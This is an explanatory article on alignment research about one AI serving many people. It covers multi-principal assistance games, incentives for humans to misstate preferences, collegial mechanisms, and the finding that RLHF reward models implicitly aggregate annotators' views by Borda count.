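# Aligning one AI to many people: Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work on multiple principals and hidden context

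## What changes when one AI serves many people who disagree?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to people's intentions and values. Much of its early theory described one person and one machine, but few systems in use fit that description. A chatbot answers millions of people, and a driverless car affects its passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. When those people want different things, the system can't satisfy all of them, and somebody has to decide, openly or by default, how much each person's wishes count. Economists and philosophers have worked on that problem for more than two centuries, in a field called social choice theory.

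Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs its Algorithmic Alignment Group, has approached the problem from computer science in three papers with different co-authors. Two date from 2020, when he was at the University of California, Berkeley. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), appeared in July at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Its sequel, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), appeared in December at a workshop of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Both examine whether people would be truthful about what they want to a system that serves several of them. The third paper, *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), appeared at the conference ICLR in 2024 and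 examines how ordinary training handles unrecorded differences among people.

### One person and one robot

The 2020 papers build on the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out this model for a single person, the principal, who acts in a shared world with a robot. The person knows her own utility, a number for how good each outcome is for her, but the robot starts with only a range of guesses about it. Both receive her utility as their payoff. The robot still does not take on her tastes. If she shows every morning that she wants coffee, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

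Because the person and the robot receive the same payoff, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, though the rules require neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about making paperclips and staples. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the robot saw two staples, it would infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best equilibrium of this game, she makes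 one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

Strictly speaking, her action misreports her taste, but this does no harm because anything that improves the robot's later work benefits them both. Researchers still study the single-person game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has one human and one assistant, and lets the human's preferences change from round to round.

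### A second person

The 2016 paper suggested an extension, "akin to mechanism design", in which the robot would serve a group with competing objectives. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues took up this idea as the multi-principal assistance game, in which several people each have a private utility. Each person tries to maximise their own utility, while the robot tries to maximise a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utilities into one score for the group.

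To see how that affects the shared goal, we can extend the office-supplies game to two people who both use whatever the robot makes. The first has θ = 0.49, as before, and the second has θ = 0.9, a strong preference for paperclips.

| Robot makes | First person | Second person | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 81 | 125.1 | 44.1 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 45.9 | 9 | 54.9 | 9 |

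A robot that knew both people's utilities and maximised their sum would make 90 paperclips. The first person would rather have 50 of each. If she can convince the robot that paperclips are worthless to her, it calculates a sum of 100 for 50 of each, against 81 and 99 for the other two options, so it makes 50 of each. She gains 5.9 and the second person loses 31. Distorting her behaviour helped the robot serve her when she was its only principal, but here it stops the robot from maximising the two people's combined utility. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that it is very hard to design a system that removes the temptation to mislead it, and the 2020 papers look for conditions under which that temptation is weaker.

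The table also shows that "serving the group" is not yet a definite instruction. The sum, which economists call the utilitarian criterion, favours 90 paperclips. The egalitarian criterion judges each outcome by how the worst-off person does, and it favours 50 of each. More data about the two people would not settle which rule to use, because both rules already use all the data there is. Fickinger and colleagues name both criteria and then use the sum.

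Developers of language-model agents now face this situation. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the usual chat format has a slot for only one user, so messages from several people must share it, each labeled with its sender's name. The paper calls the move from one principal to several "a qualitative shift" that affects how developers train and test agents.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

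To maximise a sum of utilities, the robot needs information on how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as well as the order in which they rank them. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues' December paper, two people face three actions. The first person's utilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the second's are (0, 0.4, 0.6). The totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the middle action is best for the group even though it is nobody's first choice.

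If the numbers were instead (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), each person would rank the three actions exactly as before, but the middle action would total 0.2 against 0.9 for each of the others, making it the worst. A procedure that uses only rankings receives the same input in both cases, so any single action it picks will be wrong in at least one of them.

A robot learns even less from watching people act than from seeing how they rank their options. In the July paper, people take turns choosing among options, and the robot sees what they choose but not what they get from it. If a single person always chooses her best option, the robot can watch for a while, then copy her and lose nothing. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, there are utilities for which the group's loss grows in proportion to how long the robot runs. This happens in the three-action example because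 neither person ever picks the middle action when acting for themselves, and a robot that commits to one of the actions it has seen forgoes 0.2 of total utility in every round.

Adding utilities also requires a common scale. In the July paper, as in the example, each person's utilities over all the options add up to 1, so nobody counts for more just by using larger numbers. This is still a substantive assumption, because it gives equal weight to someone for whom the matter is trivial and someone whose livelihood depends on it.

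### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than by letting them watch people at work. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the better one. The developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this last stage can magnify an error in the scores because, when the penalty is weak, a small gap between two scores can shift a large share of the chatbot's answers from one response to the other.

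Scores and choices are linked, in most RLHF work, by the Bradley-Terry model. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

The probability that an annotator picks one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option an even chance, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust the scores until the formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

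The formula thus appears to infer how strongly people prefer a response from their choices alone, by treating a more lopsided vote as a sign of a larger gap between the responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the size of a majority is a poor measure of how important an improvement is. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, so the formula assigns the two improvements about the same size. They prove that no method using comparisons alone can always find the model that a developer would most prefer. They also had five annotators assign a sum of money to each improvement, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Reward estimates trained on those sums predicted further money judgements with 56 per cent less squared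 error than estimates trained on comparisons.

Their proof concerns one developer comparing prompts, so it does not depend on disagreement among people. Money is harder to use as a measure across several people because, as Fickinger and colleagues had already noted, willingness to pay is hard to connect with utility when people's wealth differs. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's figures by the spread of those figures. This puts everyone on one scale by assumption, much as the 2020 papers do.

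Disagreement among annotators makes comparison data ambiguous in another way. Suppose 73 per cent of comparisons favour response a. Every annotator might find the choice close and pick a about three times in four, or 73 per cent of them might always prefer a while the rest, some with a great deal at stake, always prefer b. The reward model ends up with the same scores either way, because the data do not include who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that standard training then combines the annotators' views by a voting rule called Borda count, whether or not the developers intended this.

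This second problem is separate from the one about truthfulness. Even when annotators are honest, the data developers receive still merges their differences. And a complete record of who preferred what, and how strongly, would not stop anyone from exaggerating.

### Should an AI maximise aggregated preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the premise that aligning an AI with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences as far as possible, and they cite the 2020 work on multiple principals as an example of work that adopts it. They fairly present the theoretical case for the premise, which rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person and the AI have consistent preferences among gambles, in the sense of expected utility theory, if everyone holds the same beliefs about what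 is likely, and if the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever all the people do, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal ones because someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should treat every possibility as equally likely.

Some of the objections concern what people are reporting when they state a preference. Most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that is little evidence about whether the chatbot ought to do it. When annotators judge which of two responses is more harmful, a majority who do not notice a certain kind of insult will outvote the people it hurts. Other objections concern adding up people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one person's utility can be measured against another's without some further moral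 argument, and they think no developer subject to investors and national laws has the incentive to build an AI that impartially maximises everybody's welfare.

Their alternative is contractualist. People affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards it must meet, and those standards should suit its role. A driving system should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should help its user within limits that protect others. Many AI systems would serve many purposes, instead of one system ranking all outcomes for humanity. If the parties cannot agree, developers might fall back on norms the parties would hypothetically accept. Groups can each run their own system when it hardly affects anyone else.

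Defenders of aggregation can reasonably reply that negotiation does not remove the problem. Some developers already train chatbots against a written constitution, a list of principles for the system to follow. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks how to draw up a representative constitution from diverse preferences, and Halpern and colleagues make the same point about conflicts between its principles. Deciding who takes part in a negotiation, and what happens if they deadlock, amounts to choosing an aggregation rule. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which also rejects preferences as the target, warns that bargaining among people with harmful values may end up endorsing those values.

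The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers will keep collecting and combining many people's judgements. They want the result treated as evidence about standards, with vetoes or extra weight for those most at risk where justice requires it. They therefore object only to making the combined result the final goal. That doesn't settle what RLHF does to disagreement, because annotators can also disagree about whether a response meets an agreed standard.

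The proposal to give each group its own system is more open to objection. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that in four test environments, separate agents for separate users often did worse than a single coordinator, partly because work went unfinished and requests never reached the agent they concerned. The size and even the direction of the gap varied with the model and the setting, and a team lead or extra guidance could recover performance. But in the paper's everyday cases, such as researchers who share a computing budget or developers who work on the same code, each user's agent interferes with the others, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also need an agreement for those cases.

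## Will people misstate their preferences to an AI that serves them all?

An AI has to learn people's wishes before it can combine them, and the people it learns from may do better by misleading it. The 2020 papers study this in a simple version of the multi-principal assistance game. Each of N people demonstrates a task once, in whatever way she chooses. The robot infers from the demonstrations what people find rewarding, then tries to maximize the group's total utility. Fickinger and colleagues treat this as a kind of election, with the demonstrations as ballots and the robot's behaviour as the result.

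### Gibbard's theorem

A procedure is strategy-proof if each person has one action that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1978 Gibbard proved that very few procedures have this property when people may hold any preferences, even if the procedure can use chance. Every strategy-proof procedure is a lottery over procedures of two simpler kinds. In the first kind, only two outcomes can ever occur, and in the second, one person picks from a fixed menu and nobody else has any influence.

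Choosing a person at random and giving her what she wants therefore passes the test and treats everyone equally. But it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as the middle action in the earlier three-action example. The robot is built to weigh all the demonstrations against one another, and a robot that does this fails the test.

Economists have avoided the theorem's conclusion by assuming that preferences have one peak and decline steadily on either side, or that participants can pay one another. Fickinger and colleagues think neither assumption suits people demonstrating everyday tasks. They also show that, for a common type of learner, people can compute a lie that benefits them in a reasonable time, so the difficulty of the computation would not prevent lying.

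### How to exaggerate

The learner in question describes behaviour by its features, such as the number of minutes spent in each room. It looks for the rewards that make the pooled demonstrations most probable. At the solution, the robot's expected features equal the average of the features that people demonstrated. A person who knows this can work backwards. If φ(τ) stands for the features of a demonstration τ, and φ* for the features of the robot behaviour she would like best, she should demonstrate

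$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^*_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

To bring the average to her ideal, one of N people has to demonstrate N times that ideal minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. Suppose two people are teaching a robot a 40-minute cleaning round. One demonstrates 10 minutes in the kitchen, and the other wants 20. If the second person honestly demonstrates 20, the robot averages 15. If she demonstrates 2 × 20 − 10 = 30, it averages 20. With four other people who each demonstrate 10 minutes, she would have to demonstrate 60, which is longer than the round. The best she can do is to spend all 40 minutes in the kitchen, which gives an average of 16 instead of the 12 she would get by being honest.

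Fickinger and colleagues tested this in July 2020 on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. They fixed one person's preferences and computed her best demonstration against two different partners. An honest demonstration was best when the partner cared only about a feature she also valued, but a misleading route served her better when the partner cared only about the feature she did not value. Her best demonstration depended on the other person, so the system was not strategy-proof. The computation was quick, but the program was given the partner's demonstration and the robot's learning method, both of which a real participant would have to guess.

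### Making demonstrations count

The proposed remedy relies on the fact that people often live with the results of what they demonstrate. Someone who cleans the wrong room to make a point has a dirty kitchen that day. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure "collegial" if people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions. Each person then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\text{own demonstration}) + R_i(\text{robot's behaviour})$$

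where R is her reward and β is the weight she puts on the direct consequences of her demonstration.

Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and that a demonstration is a single action. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a best action directly loses at least 1 in reward, which lowers her total by at least β. The most she can gain is M, if her lie moves the robot from an action worth 0 to her to one worth M. So when β is greater than M, she does worse by lying, however the robot uses the demonstrations. A person with two equally good favourites may still consider the other people when choosing between them, but she won't demonstrate anything she likes less.

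The December paper gives the same bound for demonstrations of many steps, but that bound is too low if rewards add up across steps. A person can lie by changing a single step, giving up as little as 1 in reward, while the robot's whole run may improve for them by as much as M at each of T steps. The bound then has to be β > TM. With 40 steps and rewards up to 10, the threshold is 400 instead of 10. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the threshold also rises as the gap between a person's best and next-best actions shrinks, because a person who lies by choosing the next-best action then gives up almost no reward.

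In the December paper's gridworld, the strategic person became honest once β exceeded about 100, and the group's welfare then rose sharply. That threshold isn't comparable to M or TM, because the program weighed her direct reward against the squared distance from her feature target, which is on a different scale from the reward she gets from the robot.

### A vote among three people

A smaller weight on consequences still helps, as a vote by three people on three options shows. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. One voter values options A, B and C at u1, u2 and u3, which are in descending order and add up to 1, so a three-way tie is worth 1/3 to her.

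| The other two vote for | If she votes A | If she votes B |
|---|---|---|
| The same option | That option wins | That option wins |
| A and B | A wins | B wins |
| A and C | A wins | Three-way tie |
| B and C | Three-way tie | B wins |

Voting for C never helps her, and voting for B helps only in the last row, where she gets u2 instead of 1/3. So without consequences, she may gain by lying if u2 > 1/3. With β = 1, she also receives the value of the option she votes for. In the last row, she then gets u1 + 1/3 by voting honestly and 2·u2 by lying, so lying helps her only if 2·u2 > u1 + 1/3.

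Her possible utilities form a triangle, and the share of the triangle that each condition covers is how often it holds. One corner is complete indifference, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and along the opposite side u3 is zero and u2 runs from 0 to 1/2. The boundary of each condition is a straight line from the indifferent corner to that side, so the condition covers the same share of the triangle as it does of the side. Without consequences, the condition holds for u2 between 1/3 and 1/2, a third of the side. With β = 1, substituting u1 = 1 − u2 gives u2 > 4/9, a ninth of the side. The same steps for any β give a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)), which is 1/63 for β = 10 and never reaches zero.

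These figures are from the December paper. The July version gives 1/9 as the share of cases open to manipulation by announcing a preference but not by demonstrating it, but by the derivation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9, or 2/9.

Both fractions count the voters who could gain in some situation by misstating their preferences, but a voter has to know she is in that situation. If she thinks the other two voters are equally likely to vote in any way, she gains nothing on average by voting for B, because she loses at least as much in the second and third rows as she gains in the last.

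### From first choices to whole rankings

Even honest first choices are not enough to find the best option for the group, because that option may be nobody's favourite, as in the three-action example. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that gets each person to reveal their whole ranking.

The procedure has M rounds, where M is now the number of options. In each round, every person in turn picks an option. If she has not picked it before, the robot carries it out and she receives the reward. The option also earns points: 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and settling on an option at random, and these chances add up to one half over all the rounds. If it never stops this way, it chooses the final option at random, with each option's probability proportional to its points.

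Since people prefer rewards sooner, each has a reason to take her best remaining option first. Picking in a different order would not help her in the final draw either, because it would only move points to an option she likes less. Gibbard's theorem permits this draw because it amounts to picking a person at random and then picking an option at random from her list.

The authors measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest total utility that any option could give and the total that the procedure delivers. They prove that the distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M), where M is the number of options. For 100 options that expression is about 21, whereas the distortion of a purely random choice can reach 100. This bound does not guarantee good results in every case. In the three-action example, the procedure would pick the compromise about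 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a purely random choice would.

### Real consequences and real users

The papers' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' tweets. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues liken their extreme tweets to exaggerated demonstrations, and argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read tweets from people's work accounts, where profanity can get people into trouble. But that trouble comes from employers and colleagues, whereas in the model a demonstrator who lies loses out by acting against the preferences the robot is trying to learn. Fear of an employer would push everyone towards respectable opinions, including people who sincerely hold others.

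The remedy also works best when the robot acts rarely compared with how often people demonstrate. In the July paper, each person demonstrates many times and the robot acts once. If a person's best option is worth 0.6 and her next-best 0.4, then with more than 30 demonstrations she does better by always being honest than by any strategy that is honest less than 90 per cent of the time. But people usually want a robot that will act far more often than they demonstrate, and every additional action makes a successful lie more valuable. Paid annotators are the extreme case, because marking one chatbot response as better than another has almost no direct effect on them. Both workshop papers acknowledge that their results, which come from toy problems, need extending to more complicated situations.

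Most evidence on whether people adapt their behaviour to a learning system comes from recommendation feeds. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23. About 60 per cent said they acted to shape what the app would show them later. About 21 per cent made sure to watch the kind of video they wanted more of, and 17 per cent used likes, follows and similar signals. A few watched videos they did not enjoy so that the app would keep showing them that type. These users gave up immediate enjoyment to influence later recommendations, so a modest β evidently doesn't keep everyone honest.

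In the mathematical model that accompanies the survey, the platform's goals match each user's exactly, but users still distort their behaviour because the platform has to infer each user's group. Members of a minority watch more of their group's typical content than they otherwise would, and may avoid mainstream videos they would enjoy, so that the platform doesn't mistake them for members of the majority. One proposed remedy is for the platform to promise to ignore views of universally popular content.

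In a later experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues observed behaviour directly by giving 750 people a music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it mainly tracked listening time. Most of this resembles the teaching in the paperclip game, since people were trying to help a system serve them better. Neither study tested whether people would mislead a shared system at other people's expense.

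### Strategy-proof training from comparisons

Annotators whose comparisons are used for training have the same incentive to misstate their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted this for ordinary RLHF, and Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined it in methods designed for annotators who disagree. In one of their examples, two annotators judge responses with two features. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the second. Response a scores 1/2 on both features. Response b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators are honest, a wins with a total of 1 against 3/4, and the first annotator gets 1/2. If she answers as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, her apparent value for a falls to 0. Response b then wins by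 3/4 to 1/2, and she gets 3/4. In a more extreme example, one annotator destroys nearly all of the group's welfare by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

Their main theorem is that, with k annotators, any method that prevents this (a strategy-proof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The worst case arises when each annotator has a favourite response that is worthless to the others, and all of them share a second choice that is almost as good. The shared response is worth nearly k in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. Following Gibbard, Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a strategy-proof method must either let one person decide, who will pick her favourite, or choose between options fixed in advance, which will rarely include the shared one. This worst case requires more options than annotators, because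 with fewer, even a random choice would guarantee more than 1/k. Chatbots easily meet that condition because they have an enormous number of possible responses.

The paper's method avoids the theorem by restricting the problem. It estimates separately how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three people give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 6, and the third claims 60, the mean rises from 3 to 21 but the median stays at 2. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each annotator supplies more comparisons, provided these cover the range of possible policies well. But the method requires a record of who made each comparison, and it assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently. The two-response example breaks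 that assumption, because more of the first feature means giving up the second.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. But they assume in their proof that the median always converges on the mean, which is false for lopsided populations. If 70 per cent of people mildly dislike a feature (−1) and 30 per cent strongly like it (+5), the mean is +0.8, but the median stays at −1 however many annotators take part, so the method works against a minority with a lot at stake.

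Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. It also describes ways to combine reward models by adapting a classic auction design, in which participants pay for the losses they impose on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic annotators as an unsolved problem.

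The newest results are more favourable to ordinary RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. It proves that standard training becomes strategy-proof if annotators always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference, and if the questions in training match those in use. Each person then gets the same expected utility from the chatbot as from a system that puts each question to a randomly drawn annotator. Nobody can exaggerate, because everyone already casts a full vote on every comparison. But in the 2025 model, an annotator who would pick a response 60 per cent of the time can exaggerate by always picking it. The new proof covers a chatbot that chooses between responses in the proportions the fitted model implies, but not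 one that developers train further to favour the highest-scoring response.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the worst-case distortion of letting a random person decide has no upper limit. The damage is greatest when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They found no such pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and the random method lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse than they would have if coin flips had decided every response. These welfare figures depend on inferring how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a person who chose consistently on a trivial matter would appear to care a great deal about it.

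## How does RLHF combine preferences it cannot tell apart?

Even honest annotators disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score to reflect their different judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which compromise training produces.

### Hidden context

Standard theory gives each response a single utility, u(a). Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) instead, where z is the hidden context that the reward model does not see. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn at random, and the annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility given that z. However much data the developers collect, all they can learn about two responses is

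$$p(a, b) = \Pr_z\,[\,u(a, z) > u(b, z)\,]$$

which is the share of contexts in which a beats b, with ties counting as half.

Hidden context has four main sources. Annotators differ from one another, in which case z is the annotator's identity. Developers may pool comparisons that serve different objectives, as in an Anthropic dataset where some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Annotators may have information the model lacks, such as the date. And people make errors, which the theory treats as random noise in their utilities.

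The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Its developers ask customers which responses they find more helpful, and some of the responses are about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. As an illustration, suppose 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Responses that mention the grant would then raise average utility by 3.2 units but lose 80 per cent of comparisons.

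### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the n available:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Here a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower, which produces the same order.

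Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses exactly by Borda count when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score.

First, write r(a) for the score of response a and σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, a small change in any score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives, for every a,

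$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the actual ones. The model may predict the wrong win rate for individual pairs of responses, but its average win rate for each response is correct.

Second, let f(t) be the average predicted win rate of a response with score t against all n responses. This function is the same for every response and rises with t.

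Third, BC(a) = f(r(a)) by the first step. Since f is increasing, one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

Developers often add a penalty on large scores. The penalty adds another term that rises with the score, so the order of the responses stays the same. It is sometimes necessary because, without it, a response that won every comparison would have no finite best score.

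The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so again in 1957, but these early authors assumed that the win rates followed the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda count in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the application to RLHF and hidden context.

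### When the Borda winner is not the best response

In the paper's three-option example, the utilities depend on the hidden context as follows.

| Share of contexts | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option a has more than twice the average utility of b, and it beats each of b and c in 60 per cent of comparisons. But b beats c in 90 per cent, so b has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives scores of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The model then predicts that a beats b 46 per cent of the time and c 74 per cent. Both predictions are wrong, but they average the correct 60 per cent, as the first step of the proof requires.

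Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count amounts to replacing each utility with its percentile among the available responses and averaging the percentiles. In the contexts where a is worth 10, its percentile would be the same if it were worth 3.1. Its average utility would then be 1.86, and b really would be the better choice.

A response can therefore do well under Borda count by being widely acceptable. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give the example of a summariser with three equally common types of user. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the rest at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries narrowly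 win on Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

A response's utility in a given context can differ from its average utility. If these differences are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each, Borda count and average utility rank the responses in the same order. Simple human error may meet this condition. The Pell Grant example does not, because information about the grant matters enormously to some students and very little to others, while most responses don't vary this much in value.

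No method of training on the same comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, a and b, and two equally common contexts. Option a is always worth 0. In one world, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. In both worlds, b is worth more than a in the first context and less in the second, so the comparisons split evenly. Any method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore give each option the same score in both worlds, and its ranking will be wrong in at least one of them.

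Even recording who made each comparison wouldn't help in this example, because the comparisons still wouldn't show how much each person cares. Knowing who chose does help when people choose less consistently between options they value about equally, because one person's repeated choices then give some information about how strongly she prefers one option to another.

Average utility is not always the better goal, either. Suppose one person in a hundred values a response at 1,000 and the other 99 each value it at −10. The average is slightly positive, so a system that maximised it would choose this response over a neutral one. Borda count would give that one person no more influence than anyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the risk is greater if people can exaggerate.

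### How annotators can exploit the rule

Borda count limits what an annotator gains by overstating the strength of a preference, but annotators can still cheat in another way. Suppose three annotators rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. If a response gets one point each time an annotator ranks it above another, a gets 6, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so b wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours as the options, to show that Borda count can reject a majority's first choice. In its example, three of the five people rank blue first, but red wins.

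The three annotators who want a can make it win by pretending that b is their last choice. If they all report a, c, b, then a gets 6 points, b gets 4 and c gets 5. They misreport only which of b and c is better. If just one of them lied, a and b would tie, and if two did, a would win.

### Which responses the annotators see

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often. Otherwise, each response's Borda count becomes its average win rate against the responses in the sample. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the count can be to that sample. In their example, two groups of equal size value three responses as follows.

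| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2 per cent of comparisons. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57 per cent of the time and response 2 wins 52 per cent. When response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, response 2 ranks first. If response 3's share rises to 4 per cent, response 1 ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues derive it for direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same reasoning applies to RLHF.

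They also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although no political group in the data favoured it most, and a moderate change in the sampling put a different answer first. This is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers selected the question and had to use a model to infer how strong each group's preferences were.

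*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same sensitivity when majority preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Including b in more comparisons then helps a, because a usually beats b.

Near-duplicates cause a related problem. In the three-option example, c resembles a slightly worse version of b. Without c, a would beat b by 60 to 40 and get the higher score, so adding c makes b win. This matters in practice because chatbots readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

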